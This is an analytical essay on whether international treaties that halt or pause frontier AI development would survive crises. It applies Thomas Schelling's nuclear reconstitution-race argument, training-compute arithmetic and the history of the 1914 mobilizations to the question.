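# Reconstitution races and the stability of deep mutual limits on AI

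## What deep AI limits are and what rebuilding after them would mean

A deep limit on artificial intelligence is an agreement among states to stop developing frontier AI or to roll it back. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Most AI policy is much less restrictive. A law that requires companies to test a model before release, or to publish a safety plan, still allows them to build a stronger model the next year. A deep limit would prevent anyone from building that stronger model, possibly for decades.

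The usual motive for deep limits is fear that developers might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Even someone who thinks this fear is overblown might want to know whether a treaty based on it would last. After signing, the engineers who built the last generation of models would still know how to build them, and most of the chips would still work. Each party could therefore start again, and each would know that the other could too.

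### Chips, training compute and weights

A frontier model comes out of a training run, a very large calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. The run uses thousands of specialised chips at once. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and after the run they are saved in a file that a person can copy and store like any other. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

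How long a run takes follows from a division:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × effective FLOP per second per chip)

The word "effective" matters, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another and never reach their rated speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. A fair working figure for what a well-run job gets out of it is 4 × 10^14. On that assumption the formula gives roughly these times:

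| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times cover only the training run. A state that had dispersed its chips would also have to bring them back into one network, find the electricity, rehire people who had done such work before and allow for some failed attempts. Rebuilding could also be faster than these times, because better algorithms cut the total FLOP that a given capability needs, and a state that had kept its old weights could skip the run for any capability up to the old frontier. What matters for a treaty is therefore the reconstitution time, which runs from the decision to rebuild until the forgone capability is usable again. Training may be only a small part of that time.

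### Reconstitution, breakout and crisis stability

Reconstitution is the rebuilding of a capability that a party gave up under an agreement. The party rebuilds from its latent capacity, which includes knowledge, people, materials and equipment. Some of these may be far from ready, such as an engineer who ran large training jobs ten years ago and now teaches school, or a warehouse of unplugged chips. The mobilization base is the part of latent capacity that is organized or accessible enough to use at short notice, such as a team that still works together in a powered data centre, running permitted models on the same chips that a training run would use. A treaty could substantially shrink a country's mobilization base while leaving its latent capacity almost intact.

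For nuclear weapons, reconstitution means rebuilding a bomb that the parties once had. The term fits AI less well, because a state under a deep limit gives up the kind of large training runs it has done before and also whatever new runs would have led to, which it has never had. Strictly, reconstitution for AI means returning to the frontier as it stood when the limit was signed, but a state rebuilding in a hurry would probably go further.

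Breakout is when a party deliberately violates or leaves an agreement, secretly or openly, to gain a lead. A reconstitution race is a contest in which each side rebuilds quickly because it fears that the other will finish first. It can start without either side planning to gain a lead, and both governments may sincerely describe their own rebuilding as a response to the other's.

Whether such a race starts depends on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by moving first when conflict looks likely. This differs from arms race stability, in which neither side gains by steadily building up in ordinary years. An arrangement can have one without the other. If a treaty caps two states' missiles but the missiles all stand in the open, neither side builds more, yet in a crisis each has reason to fire before the other destroys its missiles on the ground. If the missiles are instead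 on hidden submarines and there is no treaty, both fleets may grow every year, but neither side gains by firing first.

A deep limit on AI ends the gradual race to develop it, as long as the parties comply. Whether the limit would also survive a short crisis depends on how much a state could gain by restarting development slightly before its rival.

### A halt: the MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The halt they propose would last until AI development can go ahead safely, which they think could take decades.

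The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without approval. A separate ceiling applies to post-training, which is further training after the main run to make a model more useful or skilled. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts that ceiling at 10^23 FLOP.

These numbers are low. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the earliest being GPT-4, and Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24. The draft would therefore forbid companies from repeating training runs they finished years ago, though people could keep using the AI that already exists.

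To make the ceilings checkable, the draft requires owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table above gives a sense of why a number that small might be enough: the largest cluster outside monitoring would have to run for about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. (It would reach 10^22, where the duty to report begins, in under three weeks, so some cheating in the middle band looks possible.)

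Compute ceilings alone would not fully limit capability, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so the draft also restricts research. The forbidden or supervised areas include more efficient AI chips, ways to spread training across distant sites, and training methods that would sharply reduce the compute a capable general system needs. These restrictions are meant to keep the latent capacity to rebuild from growing during the halt.

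An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous consent. A technical body under it would track chips and check how owners use them. Either government could ask for an inspection at short notice, and both would keep using their own intelligence services. If sanctions and other pressure failed, the draft would allow narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice.

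Scher and colleagues want nearly every state in the agreement because of two rough estimates of lead times. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt on others, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, so the value of a six-month lead is also unknown.

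The draft keeps the chips in service, running permitted models in monitored buildings. By the formula, a government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 ceiling in about seven hours of training. That figure assumes fast connections between the chips, which the technical body would have the power to restrict. The state would also have to go beyond 10^24 to match the models it had before the treaty.

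### A slowdown with a pause: AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, lays out a plan that is looser at the start and stranger by the end. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about a disastrous race. The nonprofit calls the new scenario "Plan A" and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without action by Washington and Beijing, it would have arrived in 2030.

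In the plan, the two governments reach their deal in 2029. For several years after that, AI development continues more slowly and in the open, with companies in several countries scaling up. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's phrase for this, a "verified slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". Around 2035 the parties pause at the level of top human experts and work on making more powerful systems safe. They go on to superintelligence in 2040, but the pause can continue if the safety problem is still unsolved.

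As in the MIRI draft, verification relies on auditing chips. Scott Alexander, who helped with the drafting, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China would send auditors to each other's data centres and chip factories. Each could then be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were at audited sites. For a country with the equivalent of a million H100s, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 15,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 19 days. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report the counterargument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That seems right as long as the open projects are advancing, but the argument needs more support once they pause.

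Plan A becomes a deep limit only when the pause begins, and by then the parties would hold far more than they do today. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan stops at "top-expert-dominating AI", which is roughly like having human workers who are cheaper and faster and whose number doubles once or twice a year. Presumably some of those workers would be excellent AI researchers. A state that broke the MIRI halt would have to restart a dormant industry under sanctions. Under Plan A, its laboratories, chips and enormous artificial workforce would already be running, and it would mainly need to give them different instructions. Plan A's pause is much shorter than the MIRI halt might be, so there are fewer years in which a crisis could disrupt it, but the mobilization base is vastly larger.

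The authors know such deals can fail. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one commenter thinks they expect the slowdown treaty to eventually collapse and the arms race to resume, and reads the plan as a way to get as much safety research as possible done before then. The same document sketches a harder alternative, Plan S, which its supporters hope would gain more than 25 years. One author wrote in that discussion that Plan S might be the better plan.

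### Where the politics stands

No binding international limit on frontier AI exists. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose is missing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5 to 20 per cent.

In the United States, the main development is the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and leading AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones limits the size of the models a company may train.

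At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The title of Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses the American name for the talks, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence, about risks and benefits. Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this. UDN's Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date for the next round of the dialogue.

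Specialists expect little more than this for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither position makes a government keen to freeze the race where it stands.

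Politics can change quickly after a disaster or a near miss, and governments might soon sign a deep limit on AI that had been unthinkable. Such a limit would face an old objection to total nuclear disarmament. Thomas Schelling, the American economist and nuclear strategist, argued that a serious crisis could set off a race to rearm. Others have answered that the ability to rearm could itself keep the peace, because a state tempted to cheat would expect its rivals to rebuild in reply. This idea is called weaponless deterrence. The two sides agree that the parties to a deep limit could undo it, but disagree about whether that ability makes the limit unstable or helps keep it in place.

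## Schelling's argument that total disarmament is unstable in a crisis

Schelling favoured large cuts in nuclear arsenals and objected only to eliminating them. He made this case in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1962, when both superpowers still officially aimed for general and complete disarmament. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) had already complained that officials talked as though disarmament could only save money.

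The subject came back in 2007, when Henry Kissinger, George Shultz and two other veterans of American security policy called for a world without nuclear weapons. President Obama adopted the goal in 2009. Hardly anyone in the new movement had asked why such a world should be safer than one with some nuclear weapons, wrote Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*. Christopher Ford, a former American envoy for nuclear nonproliferation, treats this later essay as a summary of the 1962 article. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, also collects most of the replies to it. As numbered premises, the argument goes:

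1. No agreement can abolish the mobilization base. People will still know how to build the weapons, and enough of the staff, laboratories and material will remain.
2. When a major war breaks out or looks likely, each government must assume that the others will rebuild.
3. The first government to get a few weapons can use them to coerce its rivals, or to destroy their mobilization bases before they catch up.
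4. So each government has reason to start rebuilding first.

The last line follows from the other three without anyone wanting the war or even the weapons. Schelling remarks that whatever the first side to rearm did with its bombs, it would do in self-defence.

### Having the bomb as a schedule

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and insisted that its purpose was peaceful. Two years later Schelling published an article that asked whether India had the bomb. He thought people who asked this wanted to know whether India had the expertise, staff, laboratories and equipment to make a bomb if it decided to, and didn't much care whether it had a finished one in storage. He compared the question to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

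Schelling argues that a government's ability to make nuclear weapons is best described by a schedule of how many it could produce, of what explosive power, by what date. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. India, which has built weapons since then, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. In 1993 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, made a similar point about India and Pakistan, both of which could by then assemble weapons at very short notice. He saw very little difference between an existing weapon and one that a state can assemble in a few days. Ford, who quotes him, warns against applying this too broadly, since most countries with the technical ability to build a bomb would need much longer.

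On this view disarmament never takes a state's nuclear capability to zero. It moves the dates on the schedule back, and in a crisis the gap between two states' dates matters most:

time with a monopoly = (slower state's rebuilding time + its delay in starting) − faster state's rebuilding time

Suppose one state needs 30 days to build its first weapons, and its rival needs 40 and starts five days later, after noticing. The faster state is then the only one armed for 15 days. A treaty that added two months to both rebuilding times would give diplomats longer to work, but the gap would still be 15 days. This may be why Schelling doubts that shrinking everyone's mobilization base would be enough. He says somebody would have to work through how wars begin and unfold in such a world, and that he had not seen anyone do it.

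### What the first to rearm might do

Schelling sketches three options for the winner of the race to rearm. It might drop its first weapons on the enemy's mobilization bases, keep building more, and use the growing stockpile to back a demand for surrender. It might hold its fire and threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stopped rebuilding and let in inspectors, or saboteurs, to search for its scientists, laboratories and hidden material. Or it might target the enemy's leadership and demand surrender from whoever was left.

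He also suggests a possible solution, without much confidence, in which the parties would agree to rearm together, each up to a small deterrent force, under the same inspectors who had been verifying the disarmament.

Fighting could also begin before anyone had a bomb. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling points out that high explosives, commandos or saboteurs might be enough to wreck a nuclear facility. He compares such facilities to the king in chess. Each side would fight to keep its own mobilization base and destroy the other's, and whoever won the rearmament race would have won the war.

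### Why a government that prefers peace might start

A table makes the reasoning easier to check. Its numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 10 | 0 |
| We rebuild | 8 | 3 |

Both governments prefer peace to any other outcome, and each would wait if it were sure the other would. But being caught unarmed is the worst outcome, so waiting is a risk. If *p* is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is worth 10*p* and rebuilding is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so waiting is better only when *p* is above 0.6. A government that thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to rebuild should therefore start rebuilding itself, even though it would prefer that neither did. The rival faces the same choice, so each government also has to guess what the other expects.

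If being late is less bad, so that the 0 becomes a 2, the government does better to start rebuilding only when the chance that its rival is rebuilding exceeds 67 per cent. Much of the disagreement about Schelling's argument is about that one number in the table, and more elaborate mathematics doesn't remove the dependence on it. Intriligator and Brito built a formal model in which some disarming races lead to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* traces their results to questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what would deter it. Most of the paper's alternative models suggest that arms races are unlikely to bring a stable peace either, while the results for disarmament are more complicated.

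### Kahn's version

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, raised a related worry in 1960. He imagined that an agreement had collapsed and one side had a significant lead, either because it had been cheating or because it could rearm faster. In a passage that Ford quotes, Kahn thought this side might feel compelled to perform "a great public service" by ending the arms race before a dangerous balance of terror returned, and that the most reliable way to do so would be to stop the opponent.

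Strategists call this preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Schelling worries more about preemption, in which a state attacks because it thinks the other side is about to. Good inspection can calm a government that fears an imminent attack by showing it that none is coming. Inspection does much less for Kahn's problem, where the leading side already knows that its rival is harmless today but attacks because it expects the rival to be dangerous next year.

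Kahn later called a rearmament race a "mobilization war", in which the side that mobilized most effectively over a fairly short period could dominate the other. Unlike Schelling, he also said outright that a completely disarmed world had probably never been practical.

### Whether the mobilization base would survive

The strongest part of Schelling's argument is the claim that no treaty can abolish the mobilization base. *Reaching Zero*, in The Nation, observes that the bomb rests on scientific knowledge, which nobody can confine. Japan has no nuclear weapons but could get them quickly, and the State Department has judged that about fifty other countries could build them if they chose. Schelling adds that the material is easy to hide. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or could lie at the bottom of a well, where the water would mask its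 radiation. He thinks such a hiding place would be at little risk of discovery except from a whistle-blower.

Even a very small base may be enough if the war is long. Almost none of the munitions that American forces used in the Second World War existed in September 1939. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling calls this fairly near to total disarmament and says it only slowed the United States down.

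In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Alex Bollfrass (2009), then working on a Stimson Center project about nuclear abolition, disputes how many countries could hide enough material. He argues that only the United States and Russia could conceivably keep themselves close to a weapon in secret. If he is right, most governments would have to make new material before they could build a weapon, which would take them much longer. There would then be fewer possible racers, but they would still include the United States and Russia, whose race would be the most dangerous.

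### Whether each government must expect the others to rebuild

Schelling says that a responsible government has to assume the worst of other responsible governments. Bollfrass thinks this ignores how the world would have reached zero nuclear weapons. The major powers would have given up their weapons only after deciding that they were not so decisive. They would also have arranged a swift conventional military response to violations, and US-Russian relations would have had to improve greatly. Miles (2018), in *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament*, also holds that eliminating the weapons cannot safely be separated from eliminating the reasons for having them.

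This argument is good for the day the treaty is signed but weaker for thirty years later, when other people are in office. Schelling asks whether a political party in the United States or elsewhere could campaign on leaving the treaty, and what other countries would do if one did. Nobody can rule out such a party, and rival countries would have to start planning for it well before it won an election.

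Schelling explained in 1966 why the promised conventional response might not work. In the passages Isegoria reproduces, he says the hardest strategic problem for an international force would be to halt a major country that had begun to rearm. Containing the country at its borders wouldn't stop the work inside them, unless it was vulnerable to blockade. Invading or bombing it would mean a major war, and a threat to do so might not be believable. A government would therefore be unwise to rely on that response alone while its rival rebuilt.

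### Whether a few weapons are worth having first

The most doubtful premise is that a short lead would be decisive. Bollfrass, drawing on work by Ward Wilson, argues that destroying cities has never won wars. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. A handful of nuclear weapons could destroy cities but would be bad at defeating armies.

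This only partly answers Schelling, because the winner in his scenarios mainly targets the rival's bomb programme, and a few laboratories and reactors are much easier to destroy than an army. But those scenarios are in tension with his claim that the mobilization base will survive disarmament because a government can hide the crucial material from inspectors. Material that inspectors can't find is also hard to bomb. A government with its first three weapons, and no idea where its rival has put its plutonium, would take an enormous gamble by attacking.

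A strike on a rival's mobilization bases requires knowing where they are, and Schelling expects intelligence agencies in a disarmed world to give the highest priority to finding them. An ultimatum to admit inspectors requires no target list, because the threatened government has to let them in itself. Coercion is therefore a more plausible danger than a strike, at least against a rival that had prepared.

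The historical record also fits poorly with Schelling's argument. He asks whether a government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons, but the same essay lists wars in which only one side had them, including the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Both powers eventually gave up and withdrew without using nuclear weapons. Schelling thinks they probably never seriously considered it, and credits a powerful taboo. The United States also had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme.

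None of these cases exactly matches the one Schelling has in mind. Neither Vietnam nor Afghanistan was weeks away from a bomb of its own, and many Americans in the 1940s expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. Still, Schelling writes that the urge to preempt "would dominate" and that whoever got the first few weapons would coerce or preempt. Bollfrass answers that a government would weigh the costs and benefits first, and that the temptation is far from irresistible. He seems right, because Schelling gives good reasons to expect a temptation but much less reason to be sure how governments would respond to it.

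### The comparison with taking forces off alert

A parallel dispute concerns de-alerting, which means making existing nuclear weapons slower to launch, for instance by storing the warheads away from the missiles, so that leaders have more time to find out that an alarm was false. Ford regards disarmament with a planned ability to rebuild as an extreme form of de-alerting, because the parts are further from being a weapon and take longer to put back together.

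Sceptics object to de-alerting much as Schelling objects to total disarmament. In a bad crisis each side would fear being caught unready and would hurry to put its forces back on alert, and the side that finished first would have a reason to fire. Sceptics usually cite the mobilizations of 1914. In quiet years each side would work on ways to re-alert faster, and might secretly keep a few missiles ready. Schelling adds that if a weapon's parts were separated, an enemy could disable it by destroying the missile, the warhead, or whatever carries one to the other. Keeping all the warheads in a few central stores would make this even easier.

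The underlying concern is crisis stability. *Arms and Influence* points out that bombers sent up during an alarm can't stay in the air for long. They land short of fuel, with tired crews, and less ready than before they left, so a leader who sends them up is soon under pressure to use them. A country with a hidden submarine can more safely doubt an alarm, and its enemy, knowing this, can relax a little too. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz applied this reasoning to disarmament, writing that forces able to survive an attack had removed the temptation to move first and that arsenals that existed only as a potential would bring it back.

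Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on such "virtual nuclear arsenals", proposed a milder arrangement than full abolition, in which states would take their weapons apart but keep the components, and could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. He thought a race to do so would not be unstable, because states were highly unlikely to adopt a policy of launching weapons as they reassembled them. Ford sees no basis for this confidence. Unless the slower side's means of rebuilding were invulnerable, the faster side would have strong reasons to strike, regardless of its doctrine. He also notes that people who favour de-alerting often argue that a state under pressure to launch on warning will do so regardless of official policy, so it is odd for their allies to trust official policy here. Mazarr's argument is also incomplete because a state can gain from being first without launching anything,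 if the threat is enough.

Bruce Blair, a prominent advocate of de-alerting, gave a different reason not to fear a race. He expected it to begin with some forces gradually becoming more ready. Those forces, together with inactive weapons that the enemy couldn't destroy, would then act as "ballast" for the rest of the crisis. He recalled that the Soviet Union had raised its alert level several times during the Cold War, apparently without American intelligence noticing. Ford finds this an astonishing concession and asks why anyone would take weapons off alert or abolish them if having them on alert steadies a crisis.

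That rejoinder is a little hasty. Someone could believe that ready weapons make a crisis more stable and still want to be rid of them, because serious crises are rare and accidents and false alarms can happen on any day. The bigger problem is that Blair's ballast consists of weapons. A fully disarmed world starts with none, and the danger Schelling describes comes before either side has built enough of them to feel safe.

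### What would have to be true of AI

Two parts of the argument also apply to technologies other than nuclear weapons. Knowledge of how to build them outlasts any treaty, although how easily states can keep the equipment and materials may depend on the technology. And frightened governments will assume that their rivals are rebuilding wherever they can't easily check.

The claim about an early lead depends on what the weapon can do. Five extra tanks wouldn't let a country dictate to others, but five nuclear bombs might if the other side had none. Schelling saw that quick mobilization does not always reward the side that moves first. He wrote that if the powers of 1914 had all been islands, the same military technology would have favoured the country under attack. The argument that an early lead leads to a race is general, but it applies only when the technology makes that lead valuable.

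For the argument to apply to a deep limit on AI, several things would have to be true:

1. A state could rebuild within the length of a crisis or a war. If it took ten years, most crises would be over before the work made any difference.
2. The rebuilt AI would affect who wins. Before the limit, rivals had similar models and none of them dominated the others. A state might therefore need a large gap over a rival that had rebuilt nothing, or it might have to go well beyond the old frontier.
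3. The lead would work against a country with nuclear weapons. In Schelling's disarmed world the loser of the race has no such weapons to fall back on. The United States and China would presumably keep theirs under an AI treaty, so the loser could still threaten terrible retaliation. The winner's AI would have to overcome that threat somehow, or the loser would have to fear that it could.
4. The leader could stop its rival from catching up. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, and Schelling's commandos and saboteurs would do as well against them as against a reactor. The MIRI draft treaty already allows for attacks on facilities in extreme cases. A copy of a model's weights, however, is even easier to hide than plutonium in a freezer.
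5. The winner could control what it had built. A government that signed a deep limit because it feared losing control of superintelligence has a reason not to race that a bomb-builder lacks. Bollfrass's point about what disarmed governments would have come to believe is stronger here than it was for nuclear weapons. It would lose some of that strength if a government thought it could rebuild up to a safe level and stop.
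6. Leaders would have to believe enough of this to act on it. They needn't be correct. If one government wrongly thought that its rival could rebuild in a month and dominate it by the next, it would have the same reason to start as if the estimate were true.

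## The 1914 mobilizations as evidence for the argument

Schelling's main historical example of a crisis that rewarded haste is the summer of 1914. It bears on part of his argument, the claim that governments that would rather avoid a general war can end up in one because each fears getting ready too late. It can't show what happens when states race to rebuild from nothing, because none of the great powers was disarmed then.

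### From the ultimatum to the invasion of Belgium

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo, and Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia. Russia, which was allied with France, backed Serbia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. A continental government mobilized by calling up its reservists, equipping them and sending them to the frontier by rail, which could multiply the strength of its army in two weeks.

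Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) gives the dates, and often the hours, of the mobilizations. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* reports Germany's declarations of war.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
| 25–26 July | Russia secretly orders preliminary measures, and France begins its own |
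| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia orders full mobilization |
| 31 July, 1 p.m. | Germany orders preliminary mobilization, then sends ultimatums to Russia and France |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia, orders full mobilization and enters Luxembourg; France mobilizes |
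| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

The ultimatum to Russia demanded that it stop all its preparations against Germany and Austria-Hungary within twelve hours. Russia kept going.

Russia changed course between 29 and 30 July. After the government had announced a partial mobilization, its generals said they had no plan for one. They would have to improvise, and the resulting confusion on the railways would prevent a full mobilization later, leaving Russia open to attack from Germany. The ministers therefore thought they had to choose between full mobilization and backing down. Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated the difficulty because they wanted full mobilization anyway.

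### Why German mobilization meant war

A Russian or French army could mobilize and then wait on its own side of the border, but the German army had no plan for waiting. It expected to fight France and Russia together, and Russia had more men but needed longer to mobilize them. Under the Schlieffen plan, named after a former chief of the general staff, most of the German army would go through Belgium and defeat France in a few weeks, before Russia was ready, and then turn east. Each day that Russia mobilized before Germany did left Germany less time to defeat France first.

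The plan also depended on the Belgian fortress city of Liège, a railway junction whose bridges and tunnels the Germans needed intact. They could take it quickly only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. But Belgium was bound to mobilize once Germany did, and would then reinforce Liège. German units therefore had to attack as soon as the mobilization order came, long before the rest of the army was ready. According to Van Evera, the planners kept this so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and possibly the Kaiser didn't know of it.

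### Schelling's reading

Schelling finds the main fault in the machinery of mobilization. In the chapter of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria excerpts, he argues that a country prepared for war by taking the same steps it would take to launch one, so an enemy watching could not tell caution from aggression. Stopping the trains once they were running was also dangerous. He compares the timetable to rush hour at Grand Central, where any pause would throw everything into confusion. A government that stopped partway would have had its army strung out along the railways while the enemy's kept arriving.

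Schelling finds the same problem in Israel's army, which consisted largely of reservists. Calling them up took so much of the labour force that the country couldn't stay mobilized for long. Once mobilized, the government would soon have to choose between attacking and trying to negotiate a mutual stand-down. But a government can also choose not to mobilize. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union apparently avoided drastic alert measures, and he thinks this may have been deliberate.

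Van Evera adds that the leaders of 1914 barely understood the system they were operating. Bethmann's ignorance about Liège is one example. Another is the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, who seems to have thought that Russia could call up its whole army in secret. Van Evera retells a story in which the German ambassador astonished the Russian foreign ministry by arriving on the morning of mobilization with one of the red posters that announced it.

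### The dispute among historians

Barbara Tuchman wrote in 1962 that Europe's leaders tried to back away from war but military schedules dragged them forward. A. J. P. Taylor called this war by timetable. Many historians no longer accept this view, though 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) warns that every consensus about the war's origins so far has been fragile and short-lived.

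Van Evera keeps part of the older view but puts the fault in people's heads. Machine guns, barbed wire and better rifles had given defenders a large advantage, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had already shown. European soldiers believed the opposite. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, even offered a proof. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers are ahead by 1,000 bullets a minute; with guns that fire ten times as fast they are ahead by 10,000. (The ratio is still two to one, and the defenders are in a trench.)

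People who believed this thought that a day or two could decide the war. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize, saying that every hour of delay made things worse. Governments also feared missing the other side's first moves, since in 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilized on Russia's border without Russian intelligence noticing. In practice, they detected most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond in a day or two. Van Evera estimates that mobilizing first could gain a country at most two to four days, about the advantage that leaders said they feared.

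The 1914 mobilizations are good evidence that leaders thought short delays mattered, but weaker evidence that this belief decided what they did. Van Evera himself calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure". France held back its full mobilization until Germany had sent its ultimatums, and the Prussian war minister seemed willing at one point to let Germany start mobilizing two or three days after Russia. Germany also had a motive for preventive war, which was Kahn's worry rather than Schelling's. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years, and German generals said openly that they would rather fight before the expansion was complete.

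Marc Trachtenberg's essay "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" is a standard statement of the case against war by timetable. He returns to the question in *New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017). He doubts that military forces overwhelmed the politicians, because the politicians knew what they were risking. The Russian government tried to hide its preliminary measures, which it would have had no reason to do if it had thought them harmless. On 30 July the French advised Russia to continue its preparations but claim to be slowing them.

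Trachtenberg's best evidence is the telegram Bethmann sent at three in the morning on 30 July, demanding that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. The German government had thought Russia was bluffing until 29 July, when Bethmann learned of the partial mobilization. On this account the mobilizations started serious diplomacy, because nobody would make concessions until war looked likely. Trachtenberg grants that Russia's full mobilization then cut the diplomacy short. He calls that argument "largely correct", so he is further from Schelling than from Tuchman only in degree, since a government may knowingly take a risk and still lose control of what follows.

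Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), which Trachtenberg ranks as by far the most important recent book on the subject, also emphasises Russia's early measures. Clark thinks the decisions of 24 and 25 July made a general war much more likely, but he also takes Austria-Hungary's complaints about Serbia seriously. In Jervis's summary, Dale Copeland replies that the exact order of the mobilizations is a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a purely local punishment of Serbia, and that France and Russia mobilized because they correctly saw war coming within days.

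If Copeland is right, 1914 is weak evidence about governments that want peace, because one of the main governments didn't want it. The case supports Schelling's argument better if Van Evera or Trachtenberg is right, but even then it shows only that fear of being late can make a bad crisis worse. The secret Austrian mobilization of 1912 counts against any stronger claim. The powers had much the same railways and reserves then, and Austria got a head start, yet no general war followed. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the moderator of a round table with three historians said that scholars had recently described the war as improbable, since the powers had managed earlier Balkan crises. The 1912 mobilization did, however, make Russia less willing to wait the next time.

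### Whether restarting AI training would be as dangerous

Mobilization was dangerous in 1914 because rivals could see it, it was hard to reverse, going first seemed to be an advantage, and in Germany it was part of a plan of attack. If a state left a deep limit and resumed training frontier models, the training would share some of these features more closely than others.

Berlin had reliable news of Russia's full mobilization about 18 hours after the order. If a government expelled inspectors from its data centres, its rivals would know at least as quickly, but they would know less about what it meant. Reservists travelling to the frontier with rifles have few innocent explanations, whereas a data centre without inspectors might be training a forbidden model or still running only permitted ones while the government asserts its sovereignty. Rivals would also have poor information about how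 far any forbidden work had got, so they might assume the worst.

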